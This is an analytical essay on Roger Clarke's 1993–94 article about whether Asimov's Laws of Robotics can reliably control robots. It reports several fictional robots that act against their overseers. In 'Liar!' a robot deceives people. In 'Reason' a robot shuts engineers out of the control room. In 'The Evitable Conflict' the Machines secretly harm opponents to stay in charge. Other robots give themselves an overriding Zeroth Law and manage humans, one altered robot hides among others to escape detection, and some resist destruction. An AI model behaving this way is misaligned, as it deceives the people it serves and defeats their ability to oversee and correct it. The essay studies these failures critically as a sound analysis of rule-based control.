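# Roger Clarke's Analysis of Asimov's Laws of Robotics (1993–94)

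## The article and the question it asked

Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) is a two-part article about whether a written set of rules can keep machines under reliable control. It draws on the robot stories and novels of Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer whose robots have three built-in laws. *IEEE Computer*, a magazine for computing professionals, published Part 1 in December 1993 (pages 53–61) and Part 2, Clarke (1994), in January 1994 (pages 57–66).

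Clarke opens with Asimov's death on April 6, 1992. He writes that earlier writers had treated robots as something to fear, while Asimov saw a technology that people could exploit and manage. As Clarke reads him, Asimov set out to devise rules to reliably control machines that act partly on their own. Clarke asks whether such control is "likely or even possible in the real world". He also asks the narrower question of whether Asimov's fiction vindicates the laws. A careful reader can settle the narrower question from the books alone. The broader one is harder, and it matters how far an answer to one applies to the other. At the end of Part 2, Clarke concludes that rules cannot reliably constrain robots.

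Clarke signed Part 1 from the Department of Commerce at the Australian National University in Canberra. By his own account in *Roger Clarke's Personalia Page* (1995), he was a senior academic there from 1984 to 1995, in information systems (the study of how organisations use computers), after 17 years in the industry in Sydney, London and Zürich. *Supra-Organisational Research Programme*, a publication list from his company, Xamax Consultancy, shows that in those years he worked on electronic trading between firms, payment cards, government data matching, and who is liable when software goes wrong. He was not a roboticist or a literary critic, and the Asimov article was a sideline. *Roger Clarke*, the biography on his website, mentions it only as an example of his work in "many other areas". Still, the article reflects his usual concerns, as he pays more attention to auditing, legal responsibility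 and people's ability to question a computer's decision than to anything mechanical.

### The Three Laws

Asimov began writing about robots at 20, bored with a stock plot in which the robot destroys its creator. Clarke quotes him as wanting "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, Asimov compared robots to other machines that a sensible society would hold to safety standards. He wrote that his robots were likeable "because they couldn't help it".

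The article examines Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a safety standard. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or the Second.

Because the laws are ranked, a robot in the middle of a programmed task has to stop if carrying on would hurt someone. Nobody can use it as an accomplice to murder, because the First Law overrides the order. It can fend off a human attacker only if it is quick and dexterous enough to do so without causing injury. If a human tells it to let itself be dismantled, the Second Law appears to require it to comply, since its own survival comes last. Clarke grants that the laws look good at first sight, because they are simple and seem to keep humans in charge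 and rule out using robots for evil.

Clarke dates the laws to 1940, when Asimov worked them out with John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, their decisive conversation was in December 1940, the First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, and Asimov first stated all three in "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding*. Asimov credited Campbell with formulating the laws, but Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's earlier stories and only needed stating. In 1985 Asimov added a Zeroth Law, about humanity as a whole, and ranked it above the other three. Clarke discusses it in Part 2.

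Clarke quotes Neil Frude, author of *The Robot Heritage* (1984), on the odd status of the laws in Asimov's stories. Frude notes that they read like the laws of a country, which people can break, but that engineers build them into the circuits of the robot's "positronic" brain, so a robot physically cannot break them.

### What Clarke counted as a robot

Clarke defined a robot by three properties. It is programmable, so a designer can combine its computing abilities at will. It has a mechanical capability, so it acts on its surroundings as well as processing data. It is also flexible, so it can run a range of programs and handle materials in a variety of ways. The definition does not require a face, legs or much intelligence. This partly answers an objection a reader in 1993 could have raised, that the discussion was premature because brains like those of Asimov's robots did not exist. Clarke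 expected many robots to look nothing like people. He pictured a powerful computer in a safe place, linked to simpler devices that sense and act somewhere else.

By this standard, he argued, many ordinary computer systems were "arguably robotic in nature already". Automated warehouses, computer-run factories, and control systems for chemical plants and air conditioning all acted directly on the physical world. He also included data processing systems, because organisations had come to depend on them so heavily that operations staff could hardly question the computer's decisions.

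The chemical plant is a good example, but the data processing system is a doubtful one. A payroll or credit system has no mechanical capability, so it doesn't meet Clarke's own definition; it affects the world only through the clerks who carry out its results. But as with a robot, nobody intervenes before the computer's output takes effect. That seems to be the feature Clarke cared about, and his case for urgency depends on it more than on the formal definition.

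In Part 2, Clarke also distinguishes two ways to use the laws. Designers could try to build a suitable set of them into machines, as the engineers in Asimov's fiction do. Or the people who make and run machines could use the content of the laws as guidelines for their own work, from the conception of a system through testing and use to maintenance.

A robot with the laws built in has to interpret words like "harm" alone and often in a hurry, whereas an engineer who uses the laws as guidelines has colleagues to consult and time to think. A story about a robot that misreads an order is therefore evidence against building the laws in, but hardly evidence against using them as guidelines. Clarke's practical advice treats them as guidelines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later did something similar in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, a homage to Asimov in which the rules are lessons for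 robot builders. One of them is that a robot has to be able to do what its appearance leads people to expect.

### Stories as a thought experiment

Clarke says that he examines the stories "not as literature" but as a *gedankenexperiment*, German for a thought experiment, by which he means thinking through the consequences of a design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* describes the usual procedure: one imagines a situation, lets it run, sees what happens and draws a conclusion. The Roman poet Lucretius used an early thought experiment to argue that space is infinite. He imagined someone throwing a spear at the edge of space. If the spear flies on, that was not the edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it, so there is more space in either case.

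Asimov's stories fit the pattern well enough. The design is the Three Laws, the situation is whatever trouble the characters are in, and the result is what the robot does. Clarke sorts the stories by the kind of problem they raise rather than by date. His seven clusters range from the ambiguity of words to the difficulty of changing robots already in service. This arrangement lets him put a short story from 1941 next to a novel from 1985 and show the same difficulty in both. It also hides how Asimov changed the laws over 45 years. In the later novels they are tendencies of varying strength, so the reader has to keep checking which version a given robot was running.

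Evidence of this kind can refute a claim that something is impossible by describing a case in which it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia, borrowing a term from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, calls a thought experiment that does this a "necessity refuter". Here the claim would be that a robot which obeys the Three Laws always behaves as its makers would want. Because the claim covers every case, one coherent example of a robot that obeys the laws and still does something its makers would deplore is enough to refute it, even if nobody ever builds that robot.

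It also doesn't matter that Asimov invented the case to entertain people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher John D. Norton holds that thought experiments get their force from being arguments. If he is right, a reader can check whether the robot's behaviour follows from the laws and the situation, regardless of why Asimov wrote the story.

An imagined case does have to be coherent, though, which is harder than it sounds. Lucretius's proof that space is infinite seemed sound, but it fails because a space can be finite without having an edge, as a circle is. Asimov's cases can fail too, sometimes because his robots don't run the standard laws. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out that the robot in "Runaround" has a strengthened Third Law, and that the robots in "Little Lost Robot" (1947) lack the part of the First Law that forbids letting humans come to harm through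 inaction. Trouble in these stories is evidence about the altered laws, and also that people will alter them, which is a separate but fair worry. Other plots need a robot that can read minds, so they count against the laws in some imaginable world but not obviously in ours. Asimov also sometimes contradicts himself. Clarke notices that the Second Law seems to let any human order a robot's destruction, while a character in one late novel assumes the courts would have to be involved. He attributes such slips to the laws' main purpose, which was to support a series of stories.

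### What the stories cannot show

Even a coherent counterexample doesn't show how often a real machine would fail. That depends on how often each kind of situation comes up and how often the machine fails in it. A story describes one outcome in one situation, without showing how common that situation is. This matters because Clarke's conclusion is about *reliable* control, and in engineering "reliable" is a weaker word than "always". A lift brake that would fail in some conceivable circumstance is still reliable if that circumstance almost never arises. Asimov's stories can therefore show that the laws are not foolproof, but not that a machine under those laws would fail often enough to be useless.

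Counting Asimov's stories also can't show how often robots governed by the Three Laws would go wrong. Asimov more or less said so in a remark that Clarke quotes. He said there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws to provide the conflicts" his plots required, and he was relieved that he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. A robot that carries out an order and hurts nobody doesn't make much of a story, so Asimov wrote about robots that went wrong. The proportion of failures in the stories therefore reflects what magazine readers would pay for.

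The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later made a general version of this complaint. His *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) lists Asimov's robots among the things people bring up as soon as he mentions advanced AI. He objects that a story is never a rational attempt at forecasting, because a forecaster spreads probability over many outcomes while a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* reposts a summary that describes fiction as a data set that does not represent the real world.

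I think Clarke escapes most of this.

Clarke was testing a proposed design against awkward cases, not forecasting what robots would do, so a collection of stories in which things go wrong was a good source. Another of Yudkowsky's objections does apply to Clarke, which is that borrowed fiction stops people from using their own imaginations. Clarke's clusters cover the problems Asimov thought of and found dramatic, so they probably leave out dull ones.

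Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, also read the stories as tests, in their case of how people and robots cope when things go wrong. But they note that the plots leave a large gap by assuming "functional morality", which means that a robot perceives and reasons well enough to make moral decisions. A robot that cannot reliably recognize a person in a room cannot reliably avoid harming people, however "harm" is defined. Because the stories assume this ability, they make the laws look better in this respect than they are.

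### Why Clarke thought the exercise fair

Clarke concedes that analysing the laws "may seem unfair to Asimov", who needed them for plots. He defends the analysis by arguing that the laws were so familiar to working roboticists and software developers that they influenced the course of robotics, "if only subconsciously".

Clarke's best evidence of Asimov's influence on robotics is Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1958. Engelberger traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's collection *I, Robot* as a teenager, and later asked Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual. This shows that the stories drew someone important into the field, but not that the Three Laws shaped the design of Unimate or any other machine. Clarke gives no example of a machine that they did shape.

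Some people at the time denied the influence. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer kept meeting readers who believed that the laws were guiding AI research, and in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (1991) he told them that they were not. But his readers' mistake supports Clarke's case, since it shows how readily people took the laws for a working safety scheme. Specialists also went on discussing the laws. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), the roboticist Robin Murphy wrote that people were taking them seriously as a framework for discussing how humans and robots interact.

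Clarke's argument does not depend on the stronger claim about influence on designs. If engineers and the public half believe that a short ranked list of rules would keep a robot safe, it is worth finding out where such a list fails, and Asimov had spent decades looking for those failures.

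## Failures of the laws in Asimov's stories

Part 1 of the article sorts the problems in the stories into seven groups: ambiguous words, judgment, complexity, deadlock, compliance audit (checking that a robot has the intended laws, unaltered, and follows them), robot autonomy, and adaptation to change. A careful designer could fix some of these problems with better wording or engineering, but others would recur under any set of rules. Only the recurring problems support Clarke's conclusion about rules in general.

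### Ambiguous words

In "Risk" (1955), a robot at the controls of an experimental spaceship is ordered to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". Whoever gave the order meant as firmly as a human would pull, but the robot is far stronger, so it bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism. It has obeyed its order and hurt nobody, so it has broken none of the laws. This is the easiest of the failures to prevent, because the engineers could have stated the force in figures or limited the strength of the robot's arm. Clarke notes that a robot may generally ask what an order means, but that helps only if the robot notices that the order is vague.

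"Harm" is harder to define. In "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing fault produces a robot that can read minds. The robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it interprets the First Law as requiring comforting answers instead of true ones. It falsely tells the robopsychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague is in love with her. When she confronts it with the fact that its lies also hurt people, it has no permissible answer, and its mind shuts down.

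Limiting the First Law to bodily injury would have saved that robot, but it would also let a robot terrorise a child. Bodily injury isn't a clear idea either. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out that a literal First Law would forbid a self-driving car to brake suddenly, even to avoid a collision, because the passengers would get whiplash. It also cites Wallach and Allen's example of a robot surgeon that cannot make the first cut of a life-saving operation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds a household robot that has to decide whether to stop its owner from walking out into traffic, when keeping the owner indoors could also be harmful. Designers of any rule set that forbids harm can write exceptions for cases like braking and surgery, but they will not think of every case, and the exceptions will contain vague words of their own.

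The First Law also depends on how a robot defines a human. A robot has to recognise people by some description, and a designer could base that description on skin colour, height or accent. Such a robot could kill anyone who did not fit the description without breaking the First Law. The robots in *Robots and Empire* (1985) see this danger and decide to count every member of *Homo sapiens* as human.

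The definition of "human" can also become too wide. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots agree that they should obey humans whose mind, character and knowledge make them fit to give orders, whatever their physical form. One robot then decides that the other is human, and fitter than the rest. Clarke expects the boundary between humans and machines to blur as people acquire artificial organs and machines acquire human skills. A biological definition would prevent the robots from reaching this conclusion. But no wording can stop a manufacturer from installing a narrower definition, so that has to be prevented from outside the rules, through inspection and law.

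### Judgment and complexity

In "Robbie" (1940), Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie saves a small girl from a tractor by snatching her up at full speed, which knocks the breath out of her. Robbie was plainly right, but a strict reading of the First Law forbids both injuring her in the rescue and letting her come to harm by doing nothing. The robot has to judge which harm is less, and the law includes no criterion for comparing them.

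The First Law gives no way to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely grave one. Suppose one action gives somebody a 90% chance of a bruise and the alternative gives somebody else a 1% chance of death. If a death counts as 50 bruises, the first action does more expected harm (0.9 against 0.5). If a death counts as 1,000 bruises, the second does (10 against 0.9). The robot's choice depends on this ratio, which the First Law does not specify. Clarke adds that the probabilities are usually estimates, so the robot also needs judgment to set them.

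The First Law also gives a robot no way to weigh one life against many. Read strictly, it would not let a robot injure a terrorist who threatens a crowd. In several stories, Asimov relaxed it to allow harm to a few people for the sake of a greater number. A character in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" argues that robots should choose by number alone, because a robot that stopped to compare people's talents or usefulness would take too long to act. Yet a robot in *The Naked Sun* (1957) tells the man it is guarding that it must put his safety before another person's. The First Law also does not help a robot tell a good person from a bad one, so the robot might hold back the victim of an attack to keep the attacker from getting hurt.

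A robot must also judge the orders it receives. They can come from children, criminals, or well-meaning people who don't understand what they are asking for. Two people may give inconsistent orders without knowing it.

A designer could write the missing exchange rates into the rules, which would at least make the robot consistent. But someone would have to choose those rates, and people disagree about them. Even with good rates, the robot's estimates would sometimes be wrong. Any rules for acting under uncertainty, for machines or people, face this difficulty.

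Asimov tried to repair the laws by making them matters of degree, and Clarke treats the resulting complexity as a third group of problems. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), the Third Law is stronger relative to the Second on some planets than on Earth, so a robot there would question an order to destroy itself. Harm through action generally outweighs harm through inaction, other things being roughly equal. A robot prefers truth to falsehood if the harm is about the same either way. It must also decide how fast to respond and, if it has to restrain someone, how much strength to use.

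Robots with graded laws behave more sensibly than robots with absolute ones, but their owners can no longer predict what they will do. Clarke thinks a person would need a good education and a lot of concentration to follow the reasoning, or could give up and defer to a suitable robot. Deferring would defeat the purpose of having laws that people can check. Simulation and testing could make the behaviour easier to predict, but they would not restore the simplicity that made the Three Laws attractive, which came from leaving out the weights that graded laws need.

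### Deadlock

Degrees of strength also allow deadlock between clearly ranked laws. In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are stranded on Mercury with failing protection from the sun. They need selenium, so Donovan sends the robot Speedy to a pool of it 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy is still circling the pool, and when the engineers reach him he is staggering and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

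Powell works out the cause. Each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a push or pull of a certain strength. Donovan gave his order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. Speedy was very expensive, so his makers had strengthened the Third Law, which pushes him away from danger. Carbon monoxide seeping out of the ground near the pool would corrode his iron body. The danger grows as he gets closer, and at a certain distance the push equals the pull.

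The trap can be illustrated with numbers that come from neither Clarke's article nor Asimov's story. In this example, the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 100/r², where r is the robot's distance from the pool.

At r = 10 the push is 1, which is weaker than the pull of 4, so the robot moves in. At r = 4 the push is 6.25, so it backs away. The push and pull are equal when 100/r² = 4, which gives r = 5. Neither force depends on which side of the pool the robot is on, so it can travel around a circle of radius 5 but can't leave it.

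Repeating the order more urgently doesn't help much. If the order's strength rises to 25, the two forces balance where 100/r² = 25, and the robot circles at r = 2, still unable to reach the selenium. Increasing the danger doesn't free it either. The engineers in the story try this with jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy retreats, then drifts back as the gas clears. In the numerical example, doubling the danger to 200/r² widens the circle to about r = 7.1, and the robot returns to r = 5 once the extra gas has gone.

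Powell finally walks out into the sunlight, where he will soon die unless a robot rescues him. The First Law now pulls Speedy towards him. Suppose that Powell stands outside the circle, so that this pull acts directly away from the pool. A pull of 3 would only widen the circle to r = 10, where the danger supplies the remaining 1 needed to balance the order. A pull of 4 or more would match or exceed the order by itself, so no distance could restore the balance. Asimov makes the First Law override the other two, and Speedy carries Powell into the shade.

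Better engineering would prevent this particular deadlock. A robot that applied the ranking strictly would have fetched the selenium. Speedy got stuck because his makers had him weigh the laws by strength instead, and then adjusted one of the strengths. They did this because, under a strict ranking, a robot as expensive as a battleship would wreck itself to carry out a casual request.

Ranking the laws doesn't resolve conflicts within a single law, such as when two people are in equal danger or give contradictory orders of equal force. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an experiment in which a small real robot always kept a single simulated human from falling into a hole. When two were in danger, it saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%.

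Clarke proposes programming robots to recognise a deadlock and make an arbitrary choice. A robot could pick an option at random, or it could change some detail of its plan, for instance by moving a short distance, and then reconsider. Moving and reconsidering would not have freed Speedy. At r = 6 the danger pushes him away with a strength of about 2.8, while the order pulls him in with a strength of 4, so he would have gone straight back to the circle. He would have needed to choose between fetching the selenium and going home, and then stick to that choice, as the robots in *The Robots of Dawn* do.

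Any set of rules that can produce a tie needs some way to break it, but nobody can predict an arbitrary choice. That may be acceptable when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one, though it is less acceptable in a machine that people are supposed to control. Clarke lists the need for arbitrary decisions among the reasons why people might be unable to regain control of a robot.

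Time can cause another kind of deadlock. A robot that sees someone in danger could act at once, or it could gather more data and perhaps find a better plan or discover that other people are in greater danger. If it keeps gathering data, it never acts. A designer can set a deadline, but then the robot will make some hasty decisions.

Clarke also treats an order to wait as a special case of deadlock. In "Robot Dreams" (1986), a human tells a robot not to move, speak or hear until it hears its name. Clarke wonders how the robot can listen for its name without hearing anything else, and what happens if somebody mentions the name in conversation. A robot that takes the order literally might shut down most of its functions, whereas a person told to do nothing would still eat, and would stop waiting if the call could no longer come.

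Clarke's own example is a robot security guard that an intruder could disable simply by ordering it to wait. The First Law outranks that order, so the guard should still protect anyone the intruder attacks. But the ranking only settles conflicts that the robot notices, and a guard that has stopped watching will not notice the attack. Engineers could keep its sensors running while it waits. They could also make it take such orders only from authorised people, but that would mean rewriting the Second Law, which requires obedience to human beings in general.

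### Compliance audit

Unlike the robots in the previous examples, some robots in "Little Lost Robot" (1947) do not contain the laws their makers intended. Robots at a research station keep "rescuing" staff whose work involves brief and fairly harmless exposure to gamma radiation, so officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the duty to prevent harm.

The shortened law, which keeps only the ban on injuring people, protects them much less than it seems to. A robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it was quick and strong enough to catch it in time. Letting go would not count as injuring anyone, because the robot could still prevent the injury. Once the weight was falling, gravity rather than the robot would cause the injury, and the robot would have no duty to catch the weight. The officials who removed the duty to prevent harm hadn't seen that the ban on injury depended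 on it.

Restoring the missing words would close this gap, and teaching the robots how much radiation a person can safely take would remove the reason for cutting the words. Finding an altered robot is harder. The one in the story hides among 62 others that look the same, and interviewing them one by one fails to expose it, so Susan Calvin has to devise a test in which it behaves differently from the rest. Clarke also lists the risk of deliberate tampering, such as hidden routines in a robot's programming, and the difficulty of checking robots that other robots have designed and built.

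Engineers can test for some of these failures. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a program that uses Asimov's laws as a test code of ethics. The program ranks two or three possible tasks by the laws, using a simulator's evaluation of each outcome, and the researchers could then check whether the ranking was correct. Such a check can catch a program that puts obedience above human safety, but it doesn't test the simulator's evaluations. If the simulator wrongly marks a task as harmless, the program can apply the laws correctly and still favor a task that injures someone.

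In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), enemy action has damaged a military computer's sources of data, and a shortage of experienced maintenance staff has made its processing unreliable. The managers responsible hide these problems from one another and secretly adjust the data and the processing by intuition. The director trusts the results so little that he relies on his own judgment. Inspecting only the machine's rules would have revealed none of this. Clarke concludes that nobody can devise adequate tests for complex military systems that have to work against an enemy. Better audits would reduce the risk from any rule set but could not remove it in hostile conditions.

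### Autonomy

A robot can also take control from people while its laws are working as designed, because it may disobey any order that it judges would lead to harm. In "Reason" (1941), a robot on a space station that beams energy to the planets insists that it is the superior being and shuts the two human engineers out of the control room. Clarke explains the robot's conduct by the First Law, since it can hold the beam steadier than the engineers can, and a stray beam would kill people.

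"Reason" is weaker evidence than Clarke's use of it suggests. Schools Wikipedia's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2007) notes that Asimov wrote "Reason" and "Robbie" without the laws and revised both for the collection *I, Robot*, and that "Reason" still fits the laws imperfectly. The robot doesn't believe that the planets exist, so it can hardly be trying to protect the people on them. The story makes sense only if the First Law guides the robot without its knowledge.

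"The Evitable Conflict", published in 1950 and collected in Asimov's *I, Robot* the same year, is a better example. Four great computers, the Machines, manage the world's economy, and small things start to go wrong. A canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and Villafranca, the engineer in charge, loses his job. He protests that he followed the Machine faithfully and that it has since changed its answer. He also belongs to a society that opposes the Machines. When an official asks one of the Machines about the errors, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation".

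Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. Clarke interprets them as a way to persuade people that the machines are fallible and that humans still have a role. In the story itself, however, the Machines have decided that humanity needs them, so they slightly harm selected opponents to stay in charge, and they hide this because the truth would upset people. They are already applying the First Law to humanity as a whole, which Asimov later made explicit in the Zeroth Law.

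Putting obedience first would keep the engineers in the control room, but it would also produce a robot that kills on command. A robot that can refuse harmful orders must decide which orders are harmful, and it may decide wrongly or too broadly. No wording of the laws avoids the choice between these risks. Deception is easier to limit because a designer could add a rule requiring honesty. That rule would have to be stronger than the preference for truth in *The Robots of Dawn*, which gives way when the truth looks clearly more harmful than a lie.

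### Adaptation

Even a good set of laws becomes outdated. Older robots stay in service, with their weaknesses, after newer models appear. The manufacturer in Asimov's stories leases its robots instead of selling them, so that it can withdraw each one after 25 years at most. This is a sensible commercial solution that would also work for many other machines.

Modifying old robots would be harder. Clarke judges from the history of software maintenance that adding a function to an existing program is at least ten times as hard as building a new program to do the same job, but he gives no data for the figure. He also says that robots would resist destruction under the Third Law, although the laws as worded would make them submit if ordered to. His worry is more justified for the robots of the later novels, whose stronger Third Law makes them question such an order.

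The Three Laws can also become outdated as values change. They protect only human beings, not animals, plants or any intelligent life that people might discover elsewhere. A future society might care much more about these, or might value nature as a whole, and still be served by machines with the values of the late twentieth century. No wording chosen in 1940 or 1993 could have anticipated what such a society would want, so every lasting set of rules needs a way for people to amend it.

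Clarke sees amendment as difficult because most of a machine's values will be implicit, with their effects scattered through the whole system, so nobody can simply replace them. Engineers could keep the laws in one replaceable part so that their text would be easy to change. A robot's understanding of "harm" and "human" would be harder to replace, because it also depends on how the robot perceives people and what it has learned from experience.

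## Clarke's extended laws and his advice to designers and lawmakers

### The Zeroth Law

Asimov amended the laws in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where the change comes from a robot rather than an engineer. The First Law protects individual people, so a robot that follows it strictly must protect the person in front of it even when doing so puts all of humanity at risk, for example from a deadly virus. A robot in the novel senses a catastrophe coming but "can only follow the Laws". The amendment, called the Zeroth Law, forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. Asimov reworded the other three laws so that it overrides them.

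The robots arrive at the Zeroth Law by considering the definition of "human". Roboticists can change the laws by changing that definition, so one robot starts to ask whether robots could modify the laws too. The thought brings it so close to deadlock that it cannot finish the sentence. Later, facing an urgent threat, a robot states the new law anyway. Whatever the law's merits, this is a problem for anyone who hopes to control machines with built-in rules, because the robots have given themselves a rule that outranks all the others.

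The new law also depends on "humanity", a much vaguer word. Clarke points out that it can mean all individual people or something over and above them, as "the State" does. A robot using the first meaning would go by the number of people affected, but one using the second might sacrifice a great many people to preserve a civilisation. Asimov uses both ideas when he describes each life as a thread in a tapestry. A roboticist in the novel objects that humanity is an abstraction, and that nobody can point to it or see an injury to it. The robot replies that it can detect the hum of mental activity from Earth's whole population. Only a robot that reads minds could give this answer, and even that robot could not learn from the hum which policies harm humanity.

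Judging harm to humanity takes a lot of guesswork. A robot character remarks that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, and the Zeroth Law with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke thinks this overstates the difference, since harm to individuals also involves probabilities, but he agrees that harm to large groups is far harder to estimate.

An invented example shows how much can depend on those estimates. Suppose a robot believes that killing one person would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the killing would save eight lives on average. If the true figure is one in ten billion, it would save an average of only 0.8 lives, less than the one it takes. Nobody could measure a probability that small, so nobody could catch the robot's mistake. A robot that applied the ranking strictly would not make this calculation,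 because it would treat any chance of harm to humanity, however slight, as outweighing a certain death.

Asimov's robots adopt the law despite these difficulties because they judge themselves better able than anyone else to handle them. Clarke argues that the original laws gave robots limited independence, whereas the 1985 laws make them likely to manage people for their own good. A telepathic robot in the later novels steers people towards solutions. The laws would also let it erase the memory of anyone who learned of its power, on the grounds that the knowledge would harm them. The robots eventually conclude that choosing between humans is not enough and that "we must be able to shape". Without challenges, people become placid and their societies stagnate.

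Clarke also describes the robots as defining "human" and "humanity" to include themselves, and eventually to mean only themselves, so that they take over without force. This is a strained reading of *Robots and Empire*, where the robots decide to count every member of *Homo sapiens* as human. It fits "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" better. Clarke acknowledges that Asimov does not present a takeover as inevitable.

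### Rules the stories take for granted

Asimov's published laws, even with the Zeroth Law, do not fully explain how his robots behave. The stories also rely on rules that Asimov never lists, and Clarke wrote them out.

Clarke's meta-law comes from "Robbie", in which Asimov assures the reader that a robot would stop working altogether long before a fault could alter its First Law. This requires some part of the robot to monitor whether the laws still govern its actions, and to report the problem or shut the robot down if they do not. Clarke tentatively calls this part a "conscience". But a fault that can disable the First Law might also disable the monitor, and a second monitor would need a third. Clarke concludes that a robot's good behaviour can never be wholly automatic, because it depends on somebody outside the robot to design and maintain it. The meta-law could also endanger people.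 If it takes priority over every other law, a robot that detects a fault while carrying a child out of a fire has to stop.

Asimov also assumes that every robot is subject to the laws, so making one that is not would have to be illegal. A statute could bind human manufacturers, but Clarke expected robots to take over the design and manufacture of other robots. He therefore added a Procreation Law, which forbids robots to help design or make a robot that is not subject to the laws. When he first explains the idea, he describes a ban on any act by a robot that could free another robot from the laws. The version in his final list covers only design and manufacture, so it does not clearly stop a robot from tampering with one already in service.

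Clarke also addresses two gaps that concern everyday work. Under the Three Laws alone, a robot with no orders and nobody to rescue has no duty except to protect itself, so its owner would have to keep instructing it. In "Feminine Intuition" (1969), Asimov mentions that engineers design each robot for specific tasks, and Clarke turns this into a law that a robot must perform its programmed duties. Several stories also include a superordinate robot, which is in charge of other robots. The published laws allow this only if a human orders each of the others to obey it, and someone would then have to decide how far that order extends. Clarke proposes a standing duty to obey superordinate robots and another to protect them, even if the subordinate robot must sacrifice itself to do so.

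Clarke (2019), in *Principles for AI*, a collection of published guidelines, reprinted the full list in this order:

| Law | What it requires of a robot | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-law | Act only while the laws govern its actions | Clarke |
| Law Zero | Do not harm humanity or let it come to harm | Asimov, 1985 |
| Law One | Do not injure a human or let one come to harm | Asimov, 1940 |
| Law Two (a) | Obey humans | Asimov, 1940 |
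| Law Two (b) | Obey superordinate robots | Clarke |
| Law Three (a) | Protect a superordinate robot | Clarke |
| Law Three (b) | Protect itself | Asimov, 1940 |
| Law Four | Perform its programmed duties | Clarke |
| Procreation Law | Take no part in designing or making a robot outside the laws | Clarke |

Laws One to Four each yield to any higher law, but the list leaves some conflicts open. Law Two covers both human orders and a superordinate robot's orders, and only Clarke's explanation makes it clear that human orders come first. The Procreation Law has no number and no exceptions. If its position at the end of the list means it ranks lowest, a human could order a robot to build one that isn't bound by the laws, because Law Two would prevail. Law Four also produces an odd result, because self-protection outranks programmed duties. A robot built to clear landmines could decline to do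 so until a human gave it a direct order.

Clarke was more worried about the chain of command. In a democracy no single body has final authority, and lasting institutions depend on checks in several directions, such as those between the branches of a government and the voters. A hierarchy of robots has no such checks, and Clarke wrote no laws to supply them.

The extended laws are about 185 words long, three times the length of Asimov's original 61, and Clarke says that even they would not always produce the right behaviour. He saw the growing length as a warning, and argued that a real set of laws would need a much more formal approach and a basis in ethics as well as engineering. He thought the political process of agreeing on one would probably end in "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program. Clarke's nine rules show that the Three Laws seem simple partly because of what Asimov left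 unsaid, though they do not prove that a tidier set is impossible.

### The poisoned milk

A case from *The Naked Sun* (1957) shows how a human can use robots to commit murder even though they obey every law on the list. The human tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk to the victim. Neither robot knows that it is helping to kill someone. A character in the novel, angry about this kind of loophole, accuses roboticists of fraud for leaving key words out of the First Law, which really forbids only actions that a robot knows would injure someone ("to its knowledge").

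Better wording would not have saved the victim, because the First Law already forbids poisoning people and the second robot has no information that it is serving poison. A stricter law could forbid a robot to act unless it was certain that no harm would follow, but then it could never serve milk. Robots could share records of what they had put in the glass, which would stop this murderer but not one who added the poison by hand.

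A robot's ignorance can cause harm even when nobody intends any. Clarke mentions that a robot without first-aid training might move an accident victim and sever the spinal cord. In "Lenny" (1958), a robot with a mental defect from a production accident brushes aside a man's pretended blow and breaks his arm, because it does not know that bones break. Clarke concludes that laws must be part of a larger system that includes adequate senses, knowledge and reasoning. His own Procreation Law has the same weakness, since a robot that cuts gears may not know what kind of machine they will go into.

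### How far the final claim reaches

At the end of Part 2, Clarke concludes that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea Asimov began with, and that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules. He is more careful just after that conclusion, where he calls many of the weaknesses "likely" in any robotic code of conduct, and after discussing the Zeroth Law, where he writes that some are "probably inherent in any set of laws".

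Clarke's evidence supports only the careful version of his claim, because Asimov's laws and Clarke's additions are all the same kind of rule. They are short, general commands in ordinary language, ranked by importance, that the robot has to interpret on its own. Many safety rules are different. For example, a factory robot may have a switch that cuts its power whenever somebody opens the door of its cage. The switch can jam, and it deals with only one danger, but nobody has to define "harm" for it to work, and Asimov's stories have little bearing on it.

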